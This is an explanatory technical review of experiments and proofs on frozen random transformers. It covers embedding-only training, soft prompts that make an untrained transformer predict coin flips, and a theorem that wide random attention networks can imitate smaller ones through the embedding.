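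Zhong and Andreas describe the text as largely grammatical and on topic, with correct references back to Max and perhaps some narrative structure. This fits the better sentences, but the second sample also contains "Max are very bad and Max". Almost every sentence starts with Max's name, so its repetition is weak evidence that the network keeps track of him. The embedding and unembedding tables could also learn many common word sequences with little help from the layers between them. Zhong and Andreas don't compare the random transformer with a model that predicts from only the last word or two, so the samples don't show how much of the grammar depends on the frozen layers.

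The poor result on stories depends on freezing nearly everything, since Dong and colleagues found that language modeling suffers much less when only the query and key matrices are left random.

### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas explain both the successes and the failures by what they call subspace selection. A vector of width 1,024 can vary in 1,024 independent directions. They propose that embedding-only training selects a few directions in which the frozen layers happen to compute the desired function, and confines the vectors to them.

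Attention shows how this could work. Suppose that every token's vector is a mixture of the same $k$ directions, so that $x = S c_x$, where the columns of the matrix $S$ are the directions and $c_x$ holds the token's $k$ coordinates. The match between two tokens $x$ and $y$ is then

$$s(x,y) = (W_Q S c_x)\cdot(W_K S c_y) = c_x^\top \big(S^\top W_Q^\top W_K S\big)\, c_y.$$

The random matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ now matter only through the $k \times k$ matrix in the middle, which training can shape by choosing $S$. With a width of 1,024 and $k = 10$, training can adjust 10,240 entries of $S$ to set the 100 values in that matrix. A computation that needs more directions leaves training less freedom, because the number of values to set grows with $k^2$ while the number of entries in $S$ grows only with $k$. The same $S$ must also suit the value matrices and the feed-forward layers.

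To test the idea, Zhong and Andreas recorded the activations of trained networks on random inputs and calculated how much of the total variance the top ten principal components explained. For comparison, they also calculated how much the ten highest-variance neurons explained, where a neuron is a single coordinate of the activation vector.

| Task and network | Top 10 directions, at the embedding | Top 10 directions, after the last layer | Top 10 neurons, after the last layer | Any 10, if variance were even |
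|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, random | 72.9% | 44.7% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Modular addition, fully trained | 42.0% | 13.8% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Stories, random | 43.0% | 31.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Stories, fully trained | 29.5% | 17.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |

The random transformers' activations are strongly concentrated in a few directions, but each of these directions mixes many neurons, so the activations are spread over nearly all the neurons. If training had in effect picked out a small group of useful neurons and silenced the others, as pruning whole neurons does, ten neurons could account for much of the variance. This spread across neurons does not rule out every kind of hidden subnetwork, because lottery-ticket methods usually delete individual weights, and a sparse set of weights can still connect all the neurons.

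The concentration in a subspace must come largely from the trained embeddings, because it is already present at the embedding, before any random layer has acted, and is weaker after the last layer in both tasks in the table. Rank collapse, which Dong and colleagues offer as an explanation of subspace selection, probably contributes in deep networks but cannot be the main cause here.

It is less clear whether concentration also explains the failures. Zhong and Andreas argue that random transformers do worse on memorization and stories because they use fewer effective dimensions than fully trained ones. The measurements for stories fit this explanation. For memorization, the top ten directions accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance at the embedding in the random network and 15.0 percent in the fully trained one, but after the second layer the figures were 24.7 and 23.4 percent. The small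 difference after the second layer can hardly explain why the fully trained network recalled 18 times as many answers. The low storage capacity of a network with frozen feed-forward layers is a more direct explanation.

Fully trained networks can also concentrate most of their variance in a few directions. In the retrieval task, ten directions accounted for 83.5 percent of the variance after the first layer of the fully trained network, but only 30.0 percent in the random network.

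### Imitating another network

Zhong and Andreas designed a third test in which they could vary the number of dimensions directly. They generated a small random transformer, the target, with three layers, two attention heads and a vocabulary of 512 tokens. A larger random transformer then had to reproduce the target's output probabilities on random sequences of 40 tokens, again with only its embeddings trained. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target's distribution $\tilde p$ and the imitator's distribution $p$,

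$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, p) = \sum_v \tilde p(v)\, \log \frac{\tilde p(v)}{p(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

A freshly initialized transformer gives almost the same output whatever its input, which would make it too easy to imitate. Zhong and Andreas therefore enlarged the target's weights until its attention and predictions varied with the input. They also checked that the average entropy of its output, a measure of unpredictability, stayed between 2.89 and 3.02 at every width from 4 to 128, so noisier outputs alone don't explain why wider targets were harder to imitate.

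The random transformers imitated narrow targets well, but their error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 and then to 32. Across the whole range of target widths, they performed only as well as fully trained imitators with one layer instead of three, or with a width of 128 instead of 512. Zhong and Andreas take this as a sign that embedding-only training may be limited to learning computations that fit into a few dimensions.

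The test does not fully separate the effect of the number of dimensions from the effect of the amount of information, because a wider target also has more weights to reproduce. In the usual layout, the three layers have about 5,700 weights at width 12 and 38,000 at width 32. The test also doesn't rule out that suitable embeddings exist for the wider targets, since gradient descent may have failed to find them.

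Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that this second possibility deserves attention. They trained only the embeddings and unembedding on multi-hop retrieval, which requires chaining several lookups. In the sequence a a b c c a b c a, for instance, the first hop goes from the final a to the previous a and reads the b after it. The second hop goes from that b to the previous b and reads the c after it. Random networks built from attention alone scored between 29 and 35 percent on one to four hops, where guessing gives 20 percent. With residual connections and layer normalization (which rescales each vector), they scored between 86 and 96 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to easier optimization.

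When Liu and colleagues also added frozen random feed-forward layers, another standard component, the two-hop score fell from 85.7 to 66.2 percent. A fully trained network with the same components scored 100 percent.

### Where the boundary lies

Embedding-only training works best when the computation is narrow, meaning each position has to carry only a few numbers from one layer to the next. Zhong and Andreas construct by hand a two-layer transformer that does modular addition in six dimensions, using three copies of the Pizza algorithm with two dimensions each. They show that bracket matching and decimal addition also need only a fixed number of dimensions, however long the input is. Their construction for retrieval needs up to twice as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, but that number doesn't depend on the input's length either.

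Embedding-only training falls short on tasks that require storing a large amount of information, such as memorizing random answers, and on tasks that require many dimensions at once, such as imitating a wide network. Story writing requires both, because a model must store thousands of words and how they are used while also tracking grammar and plot.

This affects how much an evaluator can infer about pretraining from a successful result when training vectors on a frozen pretrained model. A gain on a narrow task such as modular addition is weak evidence of a latent ability, since random layers can support the same computation with suitable embeddings. A gain that draws on a large body of facts is harder to attribute to a short soft prompt. If a prompt stored 0.41 bits per number, as the embedding tables did, 20 vectors of width 1,024 would hold about 8,300 bits, enough for about 925 of the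 nine-bit answers.

The limits of embedding-only training are uncertain because the models tested were small. Zhong and Andreas tested memorization only at width 128, and story writing only up to width 512 and four layers. They caution that some trends may change as models grow. Greater width could extend what embedding-only training can do, since it adds trained parameters and directions to choose from, but greater depth could reduce it through rank collapse.

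## Soft prompts that make an untrained transformer predict coin flips

The perfect scores on arithmetic and retrieval came from embedding-only training. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what a soft prompt could do with a random transformer. They left every weight of a one-layer transformer random, including the embedding and unembedding, and trained only six vectors placed before the input. At a width of 128, that is 768 trained numbers, compared with about 197,000 random weights in the layer. With these vectors, the network predicted coin flips almost as well as the best possible predictor, but only on sequences about as long as those in training.

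### The coins and their ideal predictors

Each sequence comes from one coin with a fixed bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. The network reads the flips one at a time and gives a probability for the next one. Genewein and colleagues used three versions of the task. With "random coins", each sequence has a new coin, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the "two-coin mixture", the bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The "single coin" always has a bias of 0.2.

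The single coin has a trivial ideal predictor, which gives heads a probability of 0.2 every time and ignores the flips. For random coins, the ideal predictor is Laplace's rule. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2},$$

which is the fraction of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. Suppose the flips are heads, heads, tails, heads. The rule starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 and then 3/4, falls to 3/5 after the tail, and gives 4/6 for the fifth flip.

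The ideal predictor for the two-coin mixture works out which coin it is probably seeing. The coin with bias 0.8 produces those four flips with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and the other coin with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The first coin is therefore 16 times as likely, and the prediction for the fifth flip is

$$\tfrac{16}{17}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{17}\times 0.2 \approx 0.76.$$

Every head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.8 coin by four, and every tail divides them by four. The prediction therefore depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

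Genewein and colleagues score predictors by regret, which measures how much worse a predictor does than someone who knows the coin's bias. If $\pi$ is the predictor, $s$ the prompt and $\tau$ the true bias, the regret after $N$ flips is the average over many sequences of

$$-\log \pi(x_{1:N}\mid s) + \log P(x_{1:N}\mid \tau).$$

Suppose the coin's bias in the example was 0.8. Someone who knew this would give the four flips a probability of 0.1024. Laplace's rule gives them 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 3/5 = 0.05, so its regret on this sequence is ln(0.1024/0.05), or about 0.72. The ideal predictor for the two-coin mixture gives them 0.0544, so its regret is about 0.63.

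Even an ideal predictor has some regret when it has to learn the bias from the flips. According to the formulas, Laplace's rule has an average regret of about 1.6 over 50 flips of random coins, and about 2.2 over 200. On the two-coin mixture, the ideal predictor's regret levels off just below ln 2 (about 0.69), because after a few flips it assigns one coin a probability close to 1. On the single coin, the ideal regret is zero.

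### What six vectors did for an untrained network

Genewein and colleagues trained each soft prompt for 1,000 gradient steps, using 256 sequences of 50 flips at each step, or 12.8 million flips in total. They then measured regret on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips and reported the median of ten repetitions.

Soft prompts tuned to random coins and to the two-coin mixture both brought the untrained transformer's regret close to the ideal for the first 50 flips, though a gap remained. Performance degraded rapidly after that. Lengthening the prompt from six vectors to 25 (3,200 trained numbers) made little difference.

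No other kind of prefix worked on the untrained transformer. Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 sequences of six real flips. They also trained prefixes that could blend heads and tails at each position, and prefixes that could use any two numbers in place of each flip. All of these inputs pass through the random embedding, which maps two numbers to 128, so they can reach only a two-dimensional plane in the space of input vectors. A soft prompt can use all 128 dimensions, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that this extra freedom may explain its advantage.

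Genewein and colleagues conclude that "relatively complex in-context algorithms are easily available in the untrained net". But the transformer architecture may provide much of what these algorithms need. Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions. If the weights are fairly even, this average reflects the fraction of heads so far. Laplace's rule needs the same fraction with two imaginary flips added, and the prompt's vectors could stand in for those two flips. The random feed-forward part and unembedding would still have to turn the average into the right probability. They did not trace how the network does this, so averaging is only a plausible explanation.

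An untrained LSTM barely improved with a soft prompt. The training loss fell very slowly and may not have reached its minimum, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that more training would have changed the outcome. Zhong and Andreas did not test a frozen LSTM, and this result partly fills that gap, although the tasks are different.

One likely reason the LSTM failed is that it reads the prompt once and must then carry the prompt's effect forward in its internal state. If a random LSTM kept half of its state at each step, less than a thousandth of that effect would remain after ten flips. A transformer can attend to the prompt directly from every later position. Pretraining can teach an LSTM to retain information, and in the same experiments a pretrained LSTM responded to soft prompts much as a pretrained transformer did.

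### The same method on a pretrained network

For comparison, Genewein and colleagues pretrained the same architecture for 1,000 steps on sequences of 100 flips from random coins. They then froze it and trained soft prompts as before, on sequences of 50 flips.

| Target | Pretrained transformer with a soft prompt | Untrained transformer with a soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single coin | Ideal up to 50 flips, slightly worse up to 200 | No experiment |
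| Two-coin mixture | Better than without a prompt, but short of the ideal | Near the ideal up to 50 flips, then rapidly worse |
| Random coins | Pretraining task | Near the ideal up to 50 flips, then rapidly worse |

The single-coin result shows that a soft prompt can lower regret much more than a prompt of real flips can. A model that followed Laplace's rule exactly would have an average regret of about 1.5 over 50 flips of this coin. The best prompt of six real flips, one head and five tails, would lower that to about 0.6. The soft prompt of the same length lowered it to roughly zero.

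On the two-coin mixture, Laplace's rule again has a regret of about 1.5, compared with about 0.7 for the ideal predictor. Tuning a soft prompt for the pretrained transformer closed only part of this gap, and a prompt of 25 vectors did hardly better than one of six. Full weight tuning and LoRA matched the ideal predictor.

The untrained transformer therefore came near the ideal on a target that the pretrained one could not fully reach. This suggests that the prompt worked differently in each network. It does not mean that the untrained network did better, since both fell short.

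### A prompt as evidence

Genewein and colleagues explain the pretrained results with a Bayesian account of prompting. During pretraining, the network sees many sequences, each from a different coin, and learns to predict the next flip without being told the bias. The predictor with the lowest average loss on such data is a Bayesian one. It begins with a prior, which here gives every bias the same probability, and updates it as flips arrive. Its prediction averages over all the biases, weighted by how probable each one is given the flips so far:

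$$P(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \int P(x_{n+1}\mid \tau)\,P(\tau\mid x_{1:n})\,d\tau.$$

With a uniform prior, this average equals Laplace's rule, so a sufficiently flexible network that trains for long enough should approximate the rule. Other experiments support this view of pretrained networks. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compared a transformer pretrained on regression problems with the exact Bayesian predictor. The gap between them was below 0.01 on 1,000 test prompts, and it was almost zero after three or four examples.

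On this account, a prompt acts as evidence the network has already seen. For instance, after a prompt with 20 heads and 80 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 21/102, or about 0.21, and another 50 flips barely change the estimate. A long enough prompt can therefore make the network treat every coin as having a bias near 0.2. Genewein and colleagues show that the same holds for any single task with nonzero probability under the pretraining distribution.

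The account also explains the failure on the two-coin mixture. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the probability of each bias $\tau$ is proportional to

$$\tau^h(1-\tau)^t,$$

which has a single peak at $h/(h+t)$. The ideal predictor for the mixture starts with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and no sequence of flips can create them from a uniform prior. A longer prompt makes matters worse by narrowing the single peak. A balanced prompt, for example, would make the network more confident that the bias is near one half, which is wrong for both coins.

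This limit depends on the pretraining data. If pretraining had included only two coins, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prompt would leave both equally likely. Genewein and colleagues also consider an idealized predictor that mixes all computable distributions. It can be prompted to approximate any of them, although the prompt may have to be very long. A language model trained on varied text might likewise avoid this limit, but Genewein and colleagues point out that its pretraining distribution is known only implicitly, so it is hard to say which tasks it covers. They identify a second limit for tasks that require behavior unlike anything in pretraining. Petrov and colleagues also study this limit in their sorting experiments.

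The account strictly applies only to prompts made of real flips. A soft prompt consists of vectors that no flip could produce, so it does not correspond to any evidence about the coin. This is how six vectors could outperform every sequence of six flips on the single coin. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts were still limited as predicted on the two-coin mixture. They also found that the pretrained networks' internal states varied mainly along two directions, one tracking the number of flips so far and the other tracking the ratio of heads to tails. Soft prompts moved the states outside their normal range, but the states remained stable as more flips came in.

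The account cannot explain the untrained network, because without pretraining there is no prior for a prompt to narrow. On random coins, the untrained network with its prompt behaves as if it had a uniform prior and updated it correctly. It could have learned which prior to imitate only from the 12.8 million flips used to train the prompt. The frozen layers may provide a way to average flips, but the prompt must determine whether the network follows Laplace's rule or the rule for two coins, because the random weights were the same in both cases.

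### Failure beyond the tuned length

The pretrained transformer predicted well up to 200 flips, while the untrained one got worse soon after 50. This suggests a possible test of whether a prompt draws on an ability the network already had or teaches it a new one. If a pretrained network already keeps track of flips and the prompt only sets its starting state, the tracking should continue past the length used for tuning. If the prompt instead exploits accidental features of random layers, it has been fitted only to the first 50 positions and may not work beyond them.

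However, the experiments do not isolate this difference, because the two networks had different targets. The pretrained network performed well at 200 flips on the single coin, where the ideal predictor ignores the flips. The soft prompt therefore had to override the network's tracking of heads and tails, and a constant prediction of 0.2 may be easier to sustain than an accurate running estimate. Genewein and colleagues did not tune the untrained transformer to the single coin, so it might have performed well at 200 flips on that target too.

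The pretrained network was also trained on longer sequences, of 100 flips, whereas the untrained network's prompt was fitted to only 50. Random layers may respond to positions beyond the 50th in ways that the prompt cannot correct. This difference in length explains only part of the contrast, since the pretrained network was not trained on positions 101 to 200 either.

The pretrained transformers that Genewein and colleagues weight-tuned to the two-coin mixture are a better comparison, because they had to keep track of the flips and their tuning sequences were also only 50 flips long. With full weight tuning or LoRA, their predictions stayed ideal beyond 50 flips. Short tuning sequences therefore do not always cause failure on longer ones, at least when pretraining has covered greater lengths. But weight tuning changes the network, so this result cannot show how a soft prompt on frozen weights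 would behave.

Failure at longer lengths also wouldn't prove that a prompt had supplied the ability. A pretrained model can have an ability that works only at the lengths it saw in pretraining, and a prompt can be too specific to its tuning data. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that the best prompts made of real flips for pretrained predictors are very sensitive to details such as sequence length. Success is ambiguous too, because a prompt could supply a rule that also works at longer lengths. To use length as evidence, an evaluator would need to tune prompts for pretrained and untrained copies of a model to the same target, then compare how each copy's performance declines beyond the tuned length. Ideally, the pretraining sequences would be no longer than the tuning sequences.

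### How far coin flips generalize

Predicting coin flips is about as narrow as a sequence task can be. There are only two tokens and their order does not matter, so a predictor needs only the number of heads and the number of tails. Compared with the earlier tasks, this computation takes very few dimensions, so a random transformer should do well on it.

Genewein and colleagues expect soft prompts to do only slightly worse than embedding-only training on Zhong and Andreas's tasks, if their results carry over. Those results may not carry over to modular addition. To count coin flips, the network needs little more than distinct vectors for heads and tails, which a random embedding already provides. Modular addition also depends on numerical order, which a random embedding does not reflect. A soft prompt cannot change the numbers' vectors, so it would have to convey their order through attention.

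It is also unclear how much the result depends on the particular random network. Genewein and colleagues say that they varied the sampled flips and the prompt's starting values across their ten repetitions, but they do not mention using new random weights. New weights could change the result, because accuracy varied widely among Elsayed and colleagues' untrained image classifiers.

*Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* provides some evidence from outside the coin-flip family. It reports that soft prompts enabled randomly initialized transformers to memorize finite datasets. The prompts must have supplied the answers, since a random network could not have contained them.

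## A proof that random transformers can imitate smaller ones through the embedding

Experiments show only what random transformers do on the tasks tested. Prompted by the perfect scores that Zhong and Andreas had reported, Liu and colleagues asked what a random transformer can compute in principle when only its input embedding can change. They proved that, with probability 1, a wide enough random attention-only transformer can exactly reproduce the outputs of any smaller transformer with the same number of heads and layers, on inputs of any length.

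### The theorem

Call the smaller transformer the target. It has $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, and it reads a sequence of $n$ vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $X^0$. Each vector has $d_{\text{in}}$ entries. For text, it can consist of zeros and a single 1 that marks the token, so that $d_{\text{in}}$ is the size of the vocabulary. Head $h$ of layer $l$ multiplies its input by the matrices $W_Q^{l,h}$, $W_K^{l,h}$ and $W_V^{l,h}$ to get queries $Q^{l,h}$, keys $K^{l,h}$ and values $V^{l,h}$, all of size $d$. An output matrix $W_O^{l,h}$ maps the head's result back to the input size, and the layer adds up the results of its heads:

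$$A^{l,h} = \text{softmax}\big(Q^{l,h}(K^{l,h})^\top\big), \qquad X^l = \sum_h A^{l,h}V^{l,h}W_O^{l,h}.$$

The target has no residual connections, feed-forward layers or normalization.

The random transformer has the same form but works with vectors of a larger width $m$. Its query, key and value matrices $R_Q$, $R_K$ and $R_V$ and its unembedding $U$ are random and frozen. Only the embedding $E$, a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ rows and $m$ columns, can change. If $F_R$ stands for everything the frozen network does to the embedded input, the theorem is

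$$\Pr\Big[\text{for every target } T \text{ there is an } E \text{ with } F_R(X^0E) = T(X^0) \text{ for all } X^0 \text{ and } n\Big] = 1$$

whenever

$$m \ge \frac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d + H^L d_{\text{in}} \qquad (H > 1).$$

A single random draw therefore works for every target at once. The random weights can come from any continuous distribution, including the normal distribution that GPT-2 uses. Some networks fail, such as one whose weights are all zero, but the probability of drawing one is zero. The theorem also holds when each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. It differs from the better-known universal approximation theorems, which allow a new network for each function and guarantee only an approximate match.

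### The proof for one head

With one head and one layer, the target and the random network compute

$$\text{softmax}\big((XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top\big)\,XW_VW_O \quad\text{and}\quad \text{softmax}\big((XER_Q)(XER_K)^\top\big)\,XER_VU.$$

The attention weights agree for every input if $ER_Q = W_Q$ and $ER_K = W_K$. Once they agree, the outputs agree if $ER_VU = W_VW_O$ as well. Placed side by side, these conditions form one system of linear equations for $E$:

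$$E\,\big[R_Q \;\; R_K \;\; R_VU\big] = \big[W_Q \;\; W_K \;\; W_VW_O\big].$$

The left bracket contains only frozen random matrices, and the right bracket contains only the target's weights. A solution exists for every target if the columns of the left bracket are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. For a head size of 24 and an input size of 4, the left bracket has 24 + 24 + 4 = 52 columns, so the random network must be at least 52 wide.

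### Matching every path of heads

With several heads, information can take many routes through the network. A path is a choice of one head in each layer. If $C^{l,h}$ is the product of a head's value and output matrices, the output of a two-layer target is a sum over all of its paths:

$$T(X^0) = \sum_{h_1,h_2} A^{2,h_2}A^{1,h_1}X^0\,C^{1,h_1}C^{2,h_2}.$$

The proof matches the attention weights layer by layer. In the first layer, the conditions are the same as for a single head. In the second, the queries depend on which first-layer head the information came through, so there is one condition for each combination of heads:

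$$E\,R_V^{1,h_1}R_Q^{2,h_2} = C^{1,h_1}W_Q^{2,h_2}.$$

The keys need a matching set of conditions. Because the first layer's attention weights already agree, these conditions make the second layer's agree too, and the same step works for any further layers. Finally, the value products must agree along every complete path:

$$E\,R_V^{1,h_1}R_V^{2,h_2}U = C^{1,h_1}C^{2,h_2}.$$

These equations are all linear in $E$, so they again form one system, and the required width is the number of its columns. For a target with 4 heads, 2 layers, a head size of 24 and an input size of 4, the first layer needs 4 × 2 × 24 = 192 columns for its queries and keys. The second needs 4 × 4 × 2 × 24 = 768, because each of its heads can receive information from any of the four heads below. The 16 complete paths need 4 columns each, which adds 64. The total is 1,024, which equals the theorem's bound and the width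 Liu and colleagues used for bracket matching.

It remains to show that the columns are linearly independent when the matrices are random. Every entry of the large matrix they form is a sum of products of random weights. If this matrix is square, its determinant is therefore a polynomial in those weights, and the columns are independent unless the determinant is zero. For a wider network, the same argument applies to a square block of the matrix. A polynomial is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Random weights land in such a set with probability zero.

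One example with a nonzero determinant therefore completes the proof. Liu and colleagues build one from matrices of zeros and ones. They divide the 1,024 coordinates into blocks, one for each product in the equations, and arrange the blocks as a tree. Each value matrix moves information from the block for a partial path to the block for that path extended by one head. Each column then has a single 1, and no two columns have it in the same row, so the determinant is 1 or −1.

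### How wide the network must be

The number of paths is $H^L$, so the required width grows exponentially with depth. The table applies the bound to several targets. The row with one head uses the same column count, which is then $2Ld + d_{\text{in}}$.

| Heads | Layers | Head size | Input size | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 10,000 | 160,960 |
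| 1 | 12 | 64 | 768 | 2,304 |
| 12 | 12 | 64 | 768 | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹³ |

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, a head size of 64 and a width of 768. The theorem guarantees that a random network can imitate an attention-only target of that shape only if the network is about ten trillion times as wide as GPT-2. Even if the target's heads and inputs were shrunk to a single number each, the sufficient width would still be 28 trillion. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a random network of ordinary size can imitate such a target. For a target with 12 layers and one head per layer, a width of only 2,304 is enough, so depth alone is not the obstacle. A large vocabulary also requires a large width, even in a shallow network, as the second row shows for the 10,000 tokens used in the story-writing experiment.

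A better proof might lower these numbers, but Liu and colleagues show that it couldn't lower them enough using the same strategy. Any random network that works by reproducing the target's attention matrices must have a width of at least $H^{L/2}$. For 12 heads and 12 layers, the minimum width is 12⁶, or about three million.

The lower bound comes from counting unknowns. Suppose the input size is 1, so that each path multiplies the input by a single number. The target's weights determine these numbers and can make them 1 on one path and 0 on all the others. In the random network, the path numbers depend linearly on the entries of the $m \times m$ matrix $UE$. If $m^2$ is smaller than the number of paths, $H^L$, there are more equations than unknowns. The random network's path numbers then always satisfy some fixed linear relation, which at least one target violates. The bound holds even if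 the unembedding can be chosen for each target and the correct attention matrices are given.

This bound applies only to attention matching. A random network might produce the same outputs with different attention patterns, and Liu and colleagues do not establish how wide it would then need to be. It is unknown whether suitable embeddings exist for models of ordinary size.

### Residual connections, feed-forward layers and normalization

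Real transformers have parts that the theorem's networks lack. The proof extends easily to residual connections because they only add one more route per layer and more columns to the system.

Feed-forward layers are harder because they are nonlinear. Liu and colleagues extend the proof to gated feed-forward layers, which many recent language models use. A gated layer multiplies its input by two different matrices, applies a nonlinear function to one of the results, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. The random network produces several exact copies of the nonlinear factor. Because the other factor is linear, the embedding can scale each copy so that the frozen output matrix combines them correctly. The proof relies on this linear factor, so it does not cover GPT-2's plain feed-forward layers.

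The extension makes the sufficient width much larger. If the two-layer target in the first row of the table also had a gated feed-forward block with 16 hidden units in each layer, the sufficient width would rise from 1,024 to 90,304. Adding residual connections as well would raise it to 140,772.

Layer normalization breaks the exact match because it rescales each vector by an amount that depends on all of the vector's entries. In the random network, a vector contains components for every path, so its rescaling factor will generally differ from the target's by an amount that varies from token to token. A fixed embedding can't generally correct for this. Liu and colleagues exclude normalization from all their theorems, although nearly all transformers used in practice have it.

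### Can gradient descent find the embedding?

The theorem guarantees that a suitable embedding exists, but not that training will find it. Liu and colleagues tested whether it does on bracket matching and on retrieval with one to four hops, where each hop looks up the result of the one before. For each task, they set the width to the theorem's bound, which ranged from 456 to 2,280. The networks had two layers for bracket matching and one-hop retrieval, three for two hops, and four for three or four hops.

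These depths should be enough for retrieval. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers suffice for $k$ hops. Depth grows this slowly because each layer can double the length of a jump. Once every position holds the result of two hops, the next layer can join two of these jumps into four hops. But their construction uses residual connections, so it isn't one of the targets in the attention-only theorem.

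The table compares random networks with fully trained networks and with "zero-one" networks, which use the hand-built matrices from the proof, also frozen. Guessing scores 20 percent on retrieval.

| Task | Zero-one, attention only | Random, attention only | Fully trained, attention only | Zero-one, with residuals and normalization | Random, with residuals and normalization | Fully trained, with residuals and normalization |
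|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 100.0% | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| One hop | 30.2% | 29.4% | 8.4% | 100.0% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Two hops | 33.2% | 30.5% | 51.8% | 100.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| Three hops | 39.2% | 32.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 92.6% | 100.0% |
| Four hops | 39.4% | 35.2% | 95.6% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 100.0% |

In the attention-only columns, which match the theorem's setting, the random networks did poorly on retrieval. Their 94.4 percent on brackets is not impressive, since a running sum is enough to classify most bracket strings. The high retrieval scores came from networks with normalization, which the theorem does not cover. With residual connections but no normalization, the random networks scored between 5.5 and 54.3 percent on the four retrieval tasks.

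In the theorem, only the input embedding changes and the unembedding stays random. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues trained both, as Zhong and Andreas had done. The successes therefore do not show that gradient descent can solve these tasks by training the input embedding alone, and the failures happened even with the unembedding trained too.

The proof shows that suitable embeddings existed for the attention-only networks that failed at three- and four-hop retrieval, if the fully trained networks had the same layout as the random ones, as the dimensions Liu and colleagues list suggest. The linear system has a solution for any right-hand side, so the products there can come from any network with the same number of heads and layers, head size and vocabulary, including a fully trained one of the same width. With probability 1, each random network therefore had an embedding that would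 have reproduced the trained network's 99.5 percent on three hops and 95.6 percent on four. Gradient descent found embeddings that scored 32.6 and 35.2 percent.

The same argument doesn't settle the one-hop case, where the attention-only network scored 8.4 percent, well below guessing, even with every weight trained. Something in that setup prevented it from learning.

One possible reason for the failures is that the networks were only just wide enough. At the minimum width the linear system is square, and large random square matrices tend to be close to singular, so the exact solution may contain very large or finely balanced entries. Gradient descent started from embeddings with a standard deviation of 0.02 and may have had little chance of reaching that solution. Liu and colleagues also varied the width on two-hop retrieval and conclude that training can find a good embedding when the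 network is wide enough.

The arrangement of the frozen weights also matters. With residuals and normalization, the zero-one networks scored 100 percent on every task, while the random ones scored lower on all four retrieval tasks. Adding frozen random feed-forward layers to the normalized networks had no consistent effect. It lowered the random networks' score from 89.2 to 70.9 percent on four hops, much as it had on two hops, but raised it from 92.6 to 98.7 percent on three hops.

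The gap between existence and learning also appears when every weight is trainable. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study a task that alternates between facts in the input and facts that the network must have learned. Suppose the input states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and asks on what day John plays. The network can read two of the links in the input, but it must already know that a quarterback plays football. In the formal version, the input contains $k$ permutations $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ of $N$ items, the network must learn $k$ hidden permutations $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, and the answer for item $x$ is

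$$(\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x).$$

When $k$ is a power of two, a transformer with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers can compute this exactly. But Wang and colleagues prove that to learn it from full-length examples alone, either the number of examples or the running time must grow exponentially with $k$. The proof covers methods that learn from averages over the data, a standard model of gradient descent. Learning is hard because the final answer carries almost no information about any single hidden permutation. If the training data also include shorter chains, either in order of difficulty or mixed together, gradient descent needs only a polynomial number of examples.

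A similar mixture of easy and hard examples might help when only the embedding is trained. But the lack of such a mixture would not fully explain the attention-only results, because the random networks already performed poorly on a single hop.

This matters for a random-weights control, in which an evaluator trains vectors on an untrained copy of a model. If the score stays low, the random weights may still support the task with vectors that the optimizer failed to find. The control measures only what a particular training procedure can extract from random weights, which is the relevant comparison if the same procedure was used on the pretrained model. Hsu and Lai, who prove a related result for soft prompts, raise a similar concern about earlier theorems, which depend on specific weights that training may never find. Random weights remove that concern for the frozen layers, but not for the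 trained embedding.

### The embedding as a program

Liu and colleagues compare their random network to a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, usually built for one task. A universal one reads a description of any other Turing machine and that machine's input, then produces the output the other machine would have given, much as an ordinary computer runs a program. In this comparison, the frozen layers are the computer and the embedding is the program. Liu and colleagues also mention universal circuits, which are a closer match because they can imitate only circuits up to a certain size.

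In the proof, the embedding is the solution of the linear system, so it consists of the target's weights, transformed in a way that the frozen matrices undo. For example, $ER_Q = W_Q$ in the first layer, so multiplying the embedding $E$ by the frozen random matrix $R_Q$ gives the target's query matrix $W_Q$. Someone who knew the random weights could use the embedding to recover everything needed to reproduce the target.

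The target with 4 heads and 2 layers has 3,072 weights, and the embedding that makes the frozen network imitate it has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 entries. The frozen network's roughly 8.8 million random weights are the same for every target, so whatever distinguishes a network that matches brackets from one that does something else must be in the embedding.

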